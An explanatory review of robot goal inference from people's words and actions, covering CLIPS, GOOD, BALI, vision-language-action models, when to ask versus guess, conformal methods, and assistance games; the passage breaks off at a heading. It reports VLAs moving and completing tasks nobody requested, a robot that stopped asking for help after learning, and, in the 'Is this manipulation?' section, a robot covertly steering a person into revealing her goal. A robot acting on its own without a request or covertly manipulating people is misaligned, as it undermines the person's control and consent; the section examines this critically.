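Cooperative language-guided inverse plan search, or CLIPS, combines a person's words and actions in a single calculation. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) assume that the speaker works out a plan for both partners, carries out her own part and expects the robot to do the rest. She sometimes mentions a few important steps of the plan, because describing all of it would take too long. The program represents those steps as a formal command, such as "you hand me key 1, which is blue" in formal notation. A language model, given some examples, estimates how a person would put that command into English.

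The robot runs this model in reverse:

1. For each goal on its list, it works out a joint plan and the commands that the speaker might draw from it.
2. The language model estimates how probable her actual words would be as a way of expressing each command. The robot combines these estimates into one likelihood for the words, giving more weight to the commands she is more likely to choose.
3. The robot multiplies this by the likelihood of her actions under the same plan, using noisy rationality, and by its previous belief in the goal.

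The language model therefore only estimates how likely a speaker would be to phrase a given command in a particular way, and doesn't have to determine what the person wants.

When a robot infers a person's goal, it must leave its own actions out of the evidence. If it has been standing still and treats that as part of the person's plan, it will conclude that she has a goal she can reach without help.

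CLIPS chooses the robot's next action by estimating how much more time or effort each possible goal would take after each available action. It averages these estimates, weighted by the probabilities of the goals, and picks the action with the lowest average. Suppose the robot gives pasta a probability of 0.6 and soup 0.4. If it fetches the colander, dinner will take another 20 minutes if the meal is pasta and 45 if it is soup, a weighted average of 30. If it chops onions, dinner will take another 22 minutes for pasta or 35 for soup, an average of about 27. The robot should chop the onions, even though pasta is more likely and the colander would help more with pasta.

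Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a grid and 25 in a household simulator. In the grid problems, a player wants one of four gems, which are often behind locked doors. In one of these, the player asks for a single red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS picks up both. In one household problem, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the robot has to infer that she wants three of each.

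They compared CLIPS with versions that used only words or only actions, and with a program that carried out the instruction literally and as efficiently as possible, without considering the goal. They also tested GPT-4V, a 2023 model that takes text and images, and asked 100 people to judge 15 grid problems each.

| | Probability given to the right goal (grid) | Share of chosen help that was right (grid) | Length of plan relative to CLIPS (grid) | Probability given to the right goal (household) |
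|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.26 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.68 | 0.25 |
| Literal program | – | 0.65 | 1.55 | – |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | – | – |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | – | – |

Guessing among the four gems would give the right one a probability of 0.25, so the actions alone revealed very little. Adding them to the words still helped a good deal. CLIPS's answers also correlated closely with people's average answers, at 0.93 for the goal and 0.96 for how to help.

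The size of CLIPS's lead depends partly on the problems, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote to vary what the robot could learn from words and from actions. They allowed the player only one instruction in the grid. The person being helped was a simulation that followed a joint plan, much as CLIPS assumes people do. GPT-4V saw only the last frame of each animation and had no worked examples, so its score is weak evidence of how newer models would do. CLIPS must consider every goal on a list, which becomes impractical when there are many, and it cannot ask a question when it is unsure.

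### GOOD: a goal list in ordinary language

A person talking to a robot can mention a goal that no engineer listed. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for such cases called GOOD ("Goals from Open-ended Dialogue"). It keeps a list of possible goals, each written as an English sentence such as "I want cocoa" or "I want noodles", and changes the list during the conversation.

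GOOD gets its likelihoods by prompting a language model to role-play. It tells the model to speak as a person who wants cocoa, and measures the probability the model assigns to the user's words. It then does the same for noodles. "I'd like something sweet" is more probable from someone who wants cocoa, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of cocoa.

The list always includes an "Unspecified Goal", for which the model role-plays a person without being told what that person wants. If the user says "I'd like something refreshing", the unspecified goal ranks highest, because someone who wanted cocoa or noodles would be unlikely to say that. GOOD then prompts a language model to propose new goals. In every round, it also removes goals that no longer seem relevant or have ranked at the bottom for too long. It then recalculates the probabilities and chooses actions that serve the few most likely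 goals.

Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping and on household tasks with a simulated robot. They compared it with two other versions. One kept no goals and acted on the whole conversation, while the other kept goals but had a language model pick the most likely one instead of calculating probabilities. Human raters preferred GOOD's results to those of the version without probabilities, but did not rate them significantly higher than those of the version without goals in either setting. When a language model judged the results, GOOD did better than the version without goals for shopping, but not for the household tasks. The 13 human evaluations for shopping and 19 for the household tasks were too few to rule out a modest benefit, but they give little reason to think that an explicit goal list improved what the robot did.

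*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that allows for goals that develop as people talk. A user might begin with "buy cake ingredients", then ask for a vanilla cake for twelve, and add "no dairy" only after the assistant asks a question. This version can rank candidate goals by having a language model compare them in pairs and counting the wins and losses.

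In a test with 30 multiple-choice questions, this pairwise ranking found the right answer every time it was among the candidates. Asking a model directly for the best candidate, or for a probability for each one, succeeded in 56% to 63% of cases. When a language model generated the candidates, so that the right answer might be missing, pairwise ranking succeeded in only 33% of cases, about the same as the other methods. Ranking therefore seems to help little when the right goal is not among the candidates.

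In both studies, a language model also played the user. Its answers may be easier for another language model to interpret than those of a distracted cook who leaves sentences unfinished. GOOD also infers the goal only from conversation. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) presents BALI, a method that uses both conversation and the person's actions.

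### From words straight to movement

Many robots of 2025 and 2026 have no list of goals. They use a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Engineers usually start with a model trained on pictures and text, then train it on recordings of robots at work. Lee, Mo and Han (2026) note in *Act with Intent* that the part that produces the movements still learns largely by imitating demonstrations. If someone tells the robot to put an apple on a pan, her words influence how its arm moves, but the model doesn't have to represent why she wants the apple there or what else she might have meant.

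Some VLAs compute a summary of the intended outcome. The robot in *Recursive Belief Vision Language Action Models* (2026) computes it once, from the instruction and the first image, and keeps it fixed for the whole task. If the cook switched from soup to salad halfway through, the summary would still represent soup.

In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) studied how VLAs respond to the way people naturally talk. They showed people videos of tasks and asked them to write the instruction they would give another human. As the tasks grew, people compressed their instructions and left more for the listener to work out. Xu and Wu then gave robots different instructions for the same task. One instruction might specify which bin each object goes in, while another might be only "I want the objects sorted by color."

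One study measures what an instruction leaves out by checking whether it gives the action, the object and the destination for each movement. "Put the yellow mug and the blue cup away" gives four of the six details, because it doesn't say where either object goes. Across 120 tasks, the vision-language-action models (VLAs) did fairly well when they only had to find the right object in the scene. They did much worse when they had to work out what to do, or how to divide a request into separate movements.

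A robot can fail for reasons other than misunderstanding. Even with complete instructions, the VLAs were more reliable when they received one command at a time and when the arm started from a familiar position. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) reports that one of the same models, π0.5, was also sensitive to paraphrases of an instruction to put an apple on a pan, such as "Relocate the fruit so that it sits on the pan." *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) proposes using a second model to rewrite each instruction in a form that the VLA handles well.

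### When the instruction is missing or wrong

A VLA can appear to follow an instruction while relying mostly on the scene. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that received them. The training and test scenes were so similar that the model could usually infer the task from the images alone. Similarly, a robot trained in kitchens where tomatoes were always used for soup might start making soup whatever the cook asked for.

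In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six trained VLAs an empty instruction. The robot started moving every time, and with five of the six it often completed a task nobody had requested. They tried three remedies, including adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction and training a model to hold still when it had no task. The model trained this way never completed a task without a proper instruction, but it didn't reliably stay still, and it still started moving when the instruction was impossible to carry out.

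Mistaken instructions cause a similar problem. Hou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ConflictVLA-Bench*, tested eight VLAs on 1,413 simulated cases in which the instruction contradicted itself, named a missing object, wrongly described where something was, or required something physically impossible. The models completed the original task 17.3 to 56.2 percentage points less often than when the instruction was valid. The robots often still reached for the original target and failed later, which Hou and colleagues call "Failed Persistence", so a lower completion rate does not necessarily mean that the models refused. Telling the models to check the instruction first did not consistently help, and some then did worse on valid tasks. The experiment measured only movement, so it cannot show whether a model detected the error.

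A robot cannot resolve some requests by looking more carefully at the scene. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark of when robots should decline to act, includes the request "Hand me my favorite drink" in a scene with several drinks. If the robot knows nothing about the person's tastes, no choice is objectively correct.

Researchers are also trying to make VLAs reason about intentions. *IntentionVLA* (2025) argues that existing robot datasets contain too little information about what people want, and trains a model on examples that connect an instruction to an intention, an object and an action. This may help with indirect requests. But to choose between the colander and the onions, the robot needs to keep track of how likely each intention is, not just work out one likely intention.

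### The case for each design

The main argument for an explicit belief over goals is that the robot can use its uncertainty to choose help that suits several meals. An engineer can also see which meal the robot had inferred when it went wrong. CLIPS is better when engineers can list the goals and describe what each action does, because it can check the person's words against a plan and her actions. GOOD is better when people may want things that nobody anticipated, although it depends on a language model to propose them.

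The argument for VLAs is that they can control a robot's physical movements. In the CLIPS grid, picking up a key is a single command, and the simulated robot in GOOD teleported between objects. A VLA can learn to find a mug in a camera image and grip it without anyone writing a formal description of the kitchen. If the cook is willing to give instructions as specific as "Put the tomato in the pot", the robot may not need to infer the goal behind them.

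None of these studies compares an explicit belief with a VLA on the same tasks, but the two can work together. One program could infer the goal and give a VLA one plain command at a time, since Xu and Wu found that VLAs work most reliably that way. Withholding commands would not be enough to keep the arm still while the goal was uncertain, because Jang and colleagues found that a VLA starts moving even without an instruction. The program would need another way to stop it.

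## When should the robot ask, watch or test instead of guessing?

A robot that has inferred a person's probable goal still has to decide whether to act on it. Suppose the kitchen robot has seen the person wash tomatoes and fill a pot, and gives pasta a probability of 0.59. It could fetch the colander at once, ask her what she is making, wait to see what she does next, or act in a way that makes her next move more revealing. Each option has a downside, and the robot should choose the one with the lowest expected loss.

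### Comparing the costs

To compare guessing with asking, we can invent a penalty of 10 for helping with the wrong meal and 2 for interrupting her with a question. After she fills the pot, the chance that she isn't making pasta is about 0.41, so guessing pasta carries an average penalty of about 4.1. Asking carries a penalty of 2 and, if she answers correctly, removes the risk, so the robot should ask. Once she has taken the spaghetti, the chance of a mistake is about 0.03 and the average penalty for guessing is about 0.3, so the robot should help with the pasta without asking.

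With these numbers, the robot should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 0.2. In the earlier example where the cook filled a pot and said she wanted something quick, the probability of pasta reached 0.80. The robot's chance of being wrong was then exactly 0.2, so asking and guessing would be equally good.

This approach comes from research on office software. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that reads a user's incoming email and can open her calendar and draft an appointment. LookOut estimates the probability that she wants this, using a classifier that its developers first trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. It then does nothing, asks her, or goes ahead, depending on that probability and on how good or bad each outcome would be.

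For the simpler choice between acting and doing nothing, Horvitz assigns a value to each of four outcomes: the program acts or doesn't, and the user has the goal or doesn't. Let *B* be what acting gains if she has the goal, and *H* the harm it does if she doesn't. His equations then imply that the program should act when the probability of the goal is above

*p*\* = *H* ÷ (*H* + *B*)

If a wanted calendar saves four times as much trouble as an unwanted one causes, LookOut should open the calendar whenever the probability that the user wants it is above 0.2. A robot about to cut up the last tomatoes could do much more harm by guessing wrong, so its threshold should be much closer to 1.

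LookOut can also offer less help when it is unsure. If it cannot determine the day and time of a meeting, it opens the calendar at the most relevant week and leaves the rest to the user. A kitchen robot can similarly choose a task that is useful for several possible meals, as CLIPS would by chopping onions.

### Unreliable answers and unwelcome questions

The comparison so far assumes that the answer is right. But the cook may mishear the question, or the robot may mishear her answer. If the robot acts on what it hears, and that is wrong one time in ten, asking carries a penalty of 2 plus an average of 1 for the remaining mistakes. The total of 3 is still less than the 4.1 for guessing. If the answer is wrong three times in ten, the total rises to 5 and the robot would do better to guess.

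A better robot would treat the answer as evidence and combine it with what it has already seen. If wrong answers are equally likely to name either of the other two meals, this lowers the expected loss from asking to about 4.3, still slightly more than from guessing.

The penalty for asking a question also changes from moment to moment. If the cook is draining a heavy pan, it might be 5, and guessing would again be better even though the robot's belief is the same. LookOut limits this penalty by letting users ignore it. How long it waits for an answer depends on how likely the user is to want help. If no answer comes, it makes an apologetic gesture and disappears. Leonardo, the robot with the buttons, counted silence as agreement, but LookOut's rule is safer when the user may be busy.

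Sometimes the robot should watch first. After the cook fills the pot, there is about a 30% chance that she will take the spaghetti next. If she does, the robot can act with little risk. If she does something else, it can still ask. Treating all her other possible actions alike, this policy has an average penalty of about 1.5, plus any penalty for the delay, compared with 2 for asking immediately. Waiting is better if the delay adds less than about 0.5. Waiting would be a poor choice if her next few steps were likely to be the same for every meal.

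### BALI: asking when uncertainty is high

BALI, the method by Ghose and colleagues that combines a person's words and actions, decides during the task both when to ask and what to ask. At each turn, it summarizes what the person has said and done in one sentence, which might describe the likely dish, how far along it is and what could come next. A language model uses this summary, along with the person's preferences and past actions, to propose plausible meals. BALI scores each meal by how well it fits and uses the scores as the robot's belief about the person's goal. The list of meals isn't fixed, so BALI drops those that the person's actions no longer support and can add new ones.

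BALI chooses its actions by looking a few moves ahead, alternating between the robot's moves and the person's. It scores each possible action by how strongly the plausible meals and her stated preferences support it. For example, fetching fruit scores well if she wants something healthy and may be making either oatmeal or a parfait. BALI adds up the scores along each sequence of moves, carries out the first action of the best sequence, and plans again after she responds.

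BALI decides whether to ask by measuring the entropy of its belief, a standard measure of uncertainty:

*E* = −Σ *p*(goal) log *p*(goal)

Entropy is zero when the robot is certain. With *n* goals on the list, it is highest when all of them are equally likely, and that maximum is log *n*. BALI compares it with an interruption cost *C* that depends on how long ago the robot last asked. The cost is at its highest just after a question and falls in a straight line to a minimum. The robot asks when:

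*E* > *C* × log *n*

The robot asks when its uncertainty, as a fraction of the maximum possible, is greater than the current penalty for interrupting. In the soup, pasta and salad example, that fraction is about 0.70 after the cook fills the pot and about 0.12 after she takes the spaghetti. With a penalty of 0.5, the robot would ask after she fills the pot but not after she takes the spaghetti. If it had just asked something else and the penalty were still 0.9, it wouldn't ask either time.

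Ghose and colleagues describe this as weighing the information the robot expects to gain against the burden of interrupting. Their actual rule is cruder. It compares that burden with the robot's uncertainty, and leaves out how much an answer would help or how serious a mistake would be. So a robot that can't tell whether the cook wants red or white sauce may ask while she is still boiling water for the pasta, even though it could safely wait.

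### Choosing the question

Once BALI has decided to ask, it looks for the question that should reduce its entropy most. It draws candidate questions from categories such as ingredients, appliances and general food preferences, and generates several possible answers to each. For each answer, it uses Bayes' rule to compute its updated belief and the entropy of that belief. It then averages the entropy over each question's answers and chooses the question with the lowest average.

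After seeing the pot, the robot could ask "Do you want something warm or cold?" or "Are you having noodles?" If each answer clearly rules meals in or out, the first question removes about 15% of the entropy on average, because the robot already doubts that the meal is salad. The noodle question removes about 88%, because it separates pasta from soup.

BALI simplifies this calculation by treating all the answers to a question as equally likely. The robot would then give "cold" a weight of one half and greatly overestimate the warm-or-cold question, calculating a reduction of about 56%. It would still choose the noodle question here, but if the two questions were closer in value, it could choose the wrong one.

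The robot then uses the person's answer to update the summary, the list of plausible meals and the scores for its next actions. If she says she wants red sauce, the robot can fetch a tomato.

### What the questions achieved

Ghose and colleagues tested BALI in 967 simulated cooking sessions. The simulated person followed one of 30 recipes for pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, a smoothie or a parfait, and stated two preferences matching the recipe, such as "sweet" and "breakfast". The recipes averaged about 23 steps. In the main test, the robot didn't know which recipes were possible.

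The researchers compared BALI with a language model that chose each action directly, a planner that ignored the person's words, and GOOD, which infers goals from conversation. They counted every unnecessary step as a mistake by the robot.

| | Mistakes per session | Share of steps at which the robot's best guess was right |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 13.09 | 56.4% |
| Large language model alone | 11.40 | 45.4% |
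| Actions only | 11.75 | 49.8% |
| GOOD | 13.44 | 56.7% |
| BALI without questions | 4.90 | 57.5% |
| BALI with questions, small model | 4.10 | 75.2% |
| BALI with questions, large model | 3.12 | 78.9% |

BALI asked about 1.9 questions per session. The questions greatly improved its guesses, but most of the reduction in mistakes did not depend on them. Without questions, BALI made fewer than half as many mistakes as GOOD, even though it identified the meal only slightly more often. The most likely explanation is its planning, since a robot that chooses actions useful for several meals can help without knowing which one the person wants.

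One result is hard to reconcile with the others. When BALI asked questions, its last wrong guess reportedly came within the first 6% to 7% of the session on average. If so, its best guess should have been right at more than 90% of steps, but the table shows 75% to 79%.

Further tests suggest that how much a question helps depends on how well the robot can interpret the answer. When BALI had only the list of 30 recipes, asking raised its accuracy from 62.5% to 64.0%. Another version also had a large collection of ways to carry out each recipe, which it could use to calculate how strongly each action was associated with each meal. Asking raised this version's accuracy from 68.4% to 95.0% and eliminated the remaining mistakes, with only 1.2 questions per session.

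The simulated people never made mistakes or changed their minds. Only three trials involved a real robot, with partners from the researchers' group who had not worked on the project. The partners described their actions aloud and handled imitation food. In one trial, the robot asked, "Would you use the pan or the bowl to assemble the dish?" and inferred from the answer, "The bowl", that the person was making a salad. The person still marked it as a mistake when the robot later poured oil into the bowl. In another, the person asked for "something quick" and began a smoothie, and the robot started blending before it had fetched all the ingredients.

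The robot took 12 to 14 seconds to compute each step. In that time, a cook could fetch the spaghetti, which would answer the robot's question before it had decided to ask.

### Setting an error rate

An engineer may not know how bad a wrong meal or an interruption would be, but may be able to set an acceptable error rate for the robot. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that starts from such a rate. A language model proposes several things the robot could do and gives each a probability. KnowNo keeps the options that are probable enough. If one option remains, the robot carries it out, and if more than one remains, the robot asks for help.

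A statistical method called conformal prediction sets the cut-off. Suppose an engineer wants the robot to keep the right option at least 90% of the time, and has 19 earlier requests for which she knows the right option. For each request, she calculates 1 minus the probability that the language model assigned to the right option. She sorts the 19 results from smallest to largest and takes the 18th, because 18 is 90% of 19 + 1. If that result is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3.

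In the kitchen, this cut-off would keep both soup and pasta after the cook fills the pot, so the robot would ask which she wants. Once the spaghetti appears, only pasta would remain. The guarantee holds even if the language model's probabilities are poor, because the cut-off then falls, the sets grow and the robot asks more often. But it requires new requests to resemble the earlier ones, and it is an average over many requests. A robot could meet its 90% target overall and still do badly with one cook's unusual recipes.

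In simulated and physical tests, KnowNo reached user-specified success rates with 10% to 24% less human help than methods that don't guarantee those rates. *Robots That Ask For Help* acknowledges that the guarantee depends on people giving faithful help when the robot needs it. The calibration also doesn't account for errors in the robot's perception or movement.

KnowNo's rule also treats all errors alike. A 10% error rate might be acceptable for fetching a colander but reckless for adding nuts when a guest is allergic to them. An engineer would have to set different error rates for different jobs, which requires judging how bad each error would be.

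### Acting, asking or learning

A robot may understand a request but be unable to carry it out. Asking "Which bin?" does not help if the robot keeps dropping the cup. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) extends KnowNo's approach to this case with uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS).

The robot's control program first generates ten possible movements. A second program predicts the result of each, and a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, describes the results in words. The robot then faces a multiple-choice question about which result fits the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. Conformal prediction turns the answer into a set:

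- If the set holds a single movement, the robot carries it out.
- If it holds more than one option, the robot asks the person what she meant.
- If it holds only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take over the controls and correct its movement, then learns from the correction.

The guarantees also differ. KnowNo's set is meant to contain at least one acceptable option, while UPS's is meant to contain all of them. If a person says "Move the cup to a bin" and there are two bins, either would fit the instruction. KnowNo's set might contain only one, and the robot would use it without asking. Yuan and colleagues want both bins in the set so that the robot asks which one the person prefers. Someone who doesn't mind will find that question unnecessary.

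The researchers tested UPS with a robot arm that put a cup in a "clean" or "dirty" bin. With ambiguous instructions, the original control program succeeded in 35% of trials. An earlier method, which chose movements with an uncalibrated vision-language model, succeeded in 50%. UPS reached 65% by asking questions, and 80% after it also learnt from human corrections. Each result comes from only 20 trials, so each improvement is three more successes.

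The learning made the robot more capable, but it also stopped asking for help, even in trials it went on to get wrong. Before the learning, UPS made a wrong movement in two of the 20 ambiguous trials and rightly asked for help in five. Afterwards, it made a wrong movement in four and didn't ask for help in any.

UPS also needed less human control than two other ways of learning from corrections. On the cup task, people intervened for 6% of the steps, compared with 10% and 16% for the others. Yuan and colleagues counted each question as one step of intervention, since answering a question is easier than steering an arm. That weight seems reasonable for two bins, but they fixed it in advance, and a busy cook might set it higher.

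### Do language models ask at the right time?

Many of these methods would be unnecessary if a language model could detect when the robot needed to ask. Tests of UPS suggest that this ability depends heavily on how engineers prompt the model. When Yuan and colleagues asked a vision-language model to rate the options directly, its ratings were often overconfident. When they told it to reason step by step first, it tended to treat nearly everything as ambiguous, and in some versions the robot asked a question nearly every time.

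Calibration can correct for overconfidence, but this leads to large sets and needless questions. Before calibrating the model, Yuan and colleagues therefore had it list what the person might mean, estimate how likely each meaning was, and then judge the movements separately for each meaning.

One of their examples is the instruction to put a block in the hole on the side of "my dominant hand". If all ten movements put the block in the right-hand hole, a model that only compares them will probably choose one. A model that first accounts for the possibility that the person is left-handed may give some weight to "none of the above". This approach gave the best balance between including the right options and avoiding unnecessary questions, both in simulation and on the physical robot.

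The uncalibrated method, which lacks such precautions, made eight wrong movements in the 20 ambiguous cup trials and never asked for help when it should have. This fits the earlier finding that robots with vision-language-action models start moving even when nobody has given them an instruction.

The researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash to choose between movements, partly because they could see the probabilities behind its answers. The model was already old in 2026, and newer ones may judge ambiguity better. The choices were also narrow, such as two bins or two holes. A model that handles these well could still fail to ask about allergies when planning a dinner, because there it has to identify the missing details itself.

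### Questions that people can answer

A question can be informative for the robot but hard for the person to answer. The cook may not know whether she wants the 400-gram or the 500-gram tin, even if asking about weight is the quickest way for the robot to identify the right one. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) looked for questions that are both informative and easy to answer.

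Their method handles requests such as "Bring me a drink" when there are several drinks in view. A vision-language model lists each object's colour, size, shape, text, material and illustrations. The method then calculates which attribute to ask about to reduce the entropy most, assuming that the person is equally likely to want any of the objects. If every book is a different colour, for instance, one question about colour identifies the right book. When two attributes are equally informative, the method asks about the one that people find more memorable.

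Terashima and colleagues had 1,200 people look at pictures of objects, close the pictures, and rank the objects' attributes by how memorable and useful they were. Text ranked first for books and drinks, and colour ranked first for cups and rubbish bins. Size ranked last in every category.

In a crowdsourced test with 120 scenes, participants answered questions from this method and from two versions of Gemini 3.0 Pro. One version could ask anything, and the other had to choose a single attribute to ask about.

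| | Right object identified | Average rank for ease (1 is easiest) |
|---|---|---|
| Model asks freely | 79.4% | 2.67 |
| Model chooses an attribute | 73.7% | 1.97 |
| Information gain and memorability | 88.5% | 1.36 |

The model with no restrictions on its questions tended to produce long ones that mixed several attributes. The new method generated the question "Which book would you like: the red, orange or white one?", which a person can answer without reading the titles.

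In the kitchen example, these success rates would affect whether the robot should ask. If it got the meal right 79.4% of the time after asking, the expected loss from the question and the remaining mistakes would be about 4.1, the same as from guessing. At 88.5%, the loss would be about 3.2, so asking would be better.

But the test favoured the method. The researchers chose scenes in which one well-chosen attribute was enough to identify the object, and they left out objects the vision-language model failed to detect. The same model interpreted people's answers, so it may have caused some of the failures. The researchers also didn't test information gain without the memorability ranking, so we can't tell how much the ranking added. No robot took part, and each exchange ended after one question.

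BALI's question about the pan or the bowl was easy to answer and gave the robot the information it needed, but most people would have asked, "Are you making a salad?" A cook who doesn't see why the robot is asking may say "the bowl" because she plans to mix pancake batter in it, and the robot could wrongly conclude that she is making a salad.

### Making the next move revealing

When talking is difficult, a robot can try to create a situation in which the person's next action will show her goal. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) calls such situations critical decision points, which are states in which people with different goals would act differently next.

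In one example, a person and a robot have gathered vegetables that would suit either a salad or a stew. If the robot put something in the pan, it would be guessing that she wants a stew, so it fetches the remaining ingredients and leaves her to decide where the kale goes. Whether she puts it in the bowl or the pan shows whether she is making a salad or a stew.

To find these points, the robot needs a list of goals and a set of ways people might pursue each one. For any state, it compares the actions that people with different goals would probably take and adds up the disagreement between every pair of goals. It then looks several moves ahead for a sequence of steps that many of the meals need and that leads to strong disagreement. As the robot finishes the general jobs, such as fetching spoons and water, the person has to move on to more specific ones.

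Ghose and colleagues compared this strategy with two others in simulated cooking with 30 recipes. A meal took 18.7 steps on average when nobody wasted any. Their robot added 0.7 unnecessary steps per meal. A robot that updated its belief from the person's actions, without trying to influence them, added 11.0. A third robot, which chose actions to gain as much information as possible while favouring the most likely meal, added 7.0. In a trial with a physical robot, this information-seeking version fetched an onion when its partner was making a kale and tomato smoothie.

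Both parts of the method mattered. A robot that considered only how general its actions were kept avoiding the specific jobs the meal required. In a third comparison, a robot that looked for decision points but ignored what had already happened added 9.5 steps, because it combined actions in ways that made no sense in any recipe.

The rules of the simulation helped the robot infer the person's goal. The partners took turns and neither could wait, so once the robot had done the general jobs, the person had to do something that revealed the goal. A real cook could pause instead. The simulated people also acted rationally and kept the same goal. Ghose and colleagues report only two cooking cases with the physical robot, with one of the researchers as the partner. The robot could not ask questions in either setting, so the results don't show whether leaving the kale is better than asking if the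 person is making salad or stew.

### Is this manipulation?

The obvious objection to this method is that the robot manipulates the person by choosing actions for their effect on her behaviour without telling her. When it asks a question, she knows that it wants information and can refuse to give it, but she may not realise that she is giving it information when it leaves her the kale.

The same researchers also used the method against an opponent, in a game of hide-and-seek between two small wheeled robots. The seeker shows itself to make the hider flee towards a spot where its possible routes split. The seeker then moves out of sight and watches which route the hider takes. In physical trials, with a researcher driving the hider, the seeker caught it in 27 moves on average. A seeker that only tried to get close took 24 more moves. The method evidently works on people who would rather not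 reveal their plans, so it doesn't ensure that the person would welcome the robot's attention.

In the robot's defence, the kale only reveals a choice the cook was going to make anyway. The robot doesn't make salad more attractive or hide the stew pot, unlike a robot that picks its arguments to change what she wants. People learn each other's choices in much the same way, as when a guest who is unsure of the seating plan waits for the host to sit down.

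This defence is convincing only if she has already settled on a goal, as the method assumes. If she hasn't decided between salad and stew, the robot's choice of ingredients may help decide for her, and the robot will then treat the result as what she had wanted. The robot may also leave her with work she would have preferred to share. A fair test is whether the robot could openly explain its choice. Few cooks would mind hearing "I left you the kale because I wasn't sure what you were making," but the seeker in the game could not explain itself without giving away its strategy.

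## How can each side make its goal easier to read?

A cook who knows her robot is watching can help it by choosing what to do first. To make pasta, she needs a pot of water and a packet of spaghetti, which she can fetch in either order. The robot again starts with probabilities of 0.4 for soup, 0.4 for pasta and 0.2 for salad. If she fills the pot first, the probability of pasta rises only to 0.59. If she takes the spaghetti first, and the likelihoods from the earlier example still apply, multiplying gives 0.008 for soup, 0.2 for pasta and 0.002 for salad, so the probability of pasta rises to about 0.95.

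Once she has done both, the robot's confidence reaches 0.97 whichever she did first. The order matters because it affects what the robot can do between the two actions. With a penalty of 10 for helping with the wrong meal and 2 for asking, the robot should interrupt her to ask if she starts with the pot. If she starts with the spaghetti, the average penalty for guessing is only about 0.5, so the robot can put the colander in the sink straight away.

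A cook alone in the kitchen would probably fill the pot first, since the water can heat while she looks for the spaghetti. Getting the spaghetti first slows her down a little, so it is worth doing only if the robot's help saves her more time than she loses.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this kind of trade-off into a formal model, which researchers now often call an assistance game. Its two players, a person and a robot, each have a set of available actions. A hidden parameter, θ, determines how good each outcome is. In the kitchen, θ could stand for the meal she wants, or for how much she cares about taste, speed and tidiness.

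Before play starts, chance picks θ and the starting situation. Both players know how likely each value of θ was, but only the person sees which one came up. At every step they both see the current state, choose their actions and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, *R*(state, her action, its action; θ), although nobody shows the robot its score, since that could give θ away. The best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected total:

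Expected total = E[ Σ γ*ᵗ* × *R*(state, her action, its action; θ) ]

The sum runs over the time steps *t*, and E means the average over all random outcomes. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A robot that shares a person's reward function in this sense always aims to maximise her reward, and learning about θ makes it better at that. It doesn't take on her desires, so if it learns from her morning routine that she wants coffee, it should not start wanting coffee itself. Its uncertainty about θ can also give it a reason to let her switch it off, which researchers study in a variant called the off-switch game.

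If the robot helps more when it knows the meal, the person raises their shared score by revealing it and the robot raises it by finding out, so neither needs a separate instruction to teach or learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with an earlier model by Fern and colleagues, which also had a hidden goal but treated the person as part of the robot's surroundings, so it could not represent her reasons for teaching.

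### Why a good demonstration can be a poor performance

Most methods for learning from demonstrations assume that the person does the job as well as she can, apart from some noise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show that she may have good reason not to.

A person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person, where θ is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She goes first and makes two items in any mix. The robot sees what she made and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

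Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly better. If she thought only of her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that assumed she was choosing this way would learn only that θ is below a half. If it had started out treating every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, its average estimate would now be 0.25, and it would make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

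Over both turns, making one of each is her best choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would choose it only if θ were exactly 0.5. The robot is therefore wrong to assume that she chooses as if she were acting alone, because she is trying to help it.

The same thing happens in a larger test, where a person steers a robot around a grid and the robot then has to act alone. An expert demonstration goes straight to the most valuable spot and stays there, so the robot learns where that spot is but little else. An instructive demonstration visits both valuable areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, instructive demonstrations gave the robot significantly better estimates and better behaviour. They worked best when the robot expected a moderate amount of noise. A robot that expected perfect choices could not tell many reward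 functions apart, because they all predicted the same path.

The "person" in these tests was a program that calculated how to teach. They show that teaching would help, but not that people do it.

### A person who teaches and a robot that expects it

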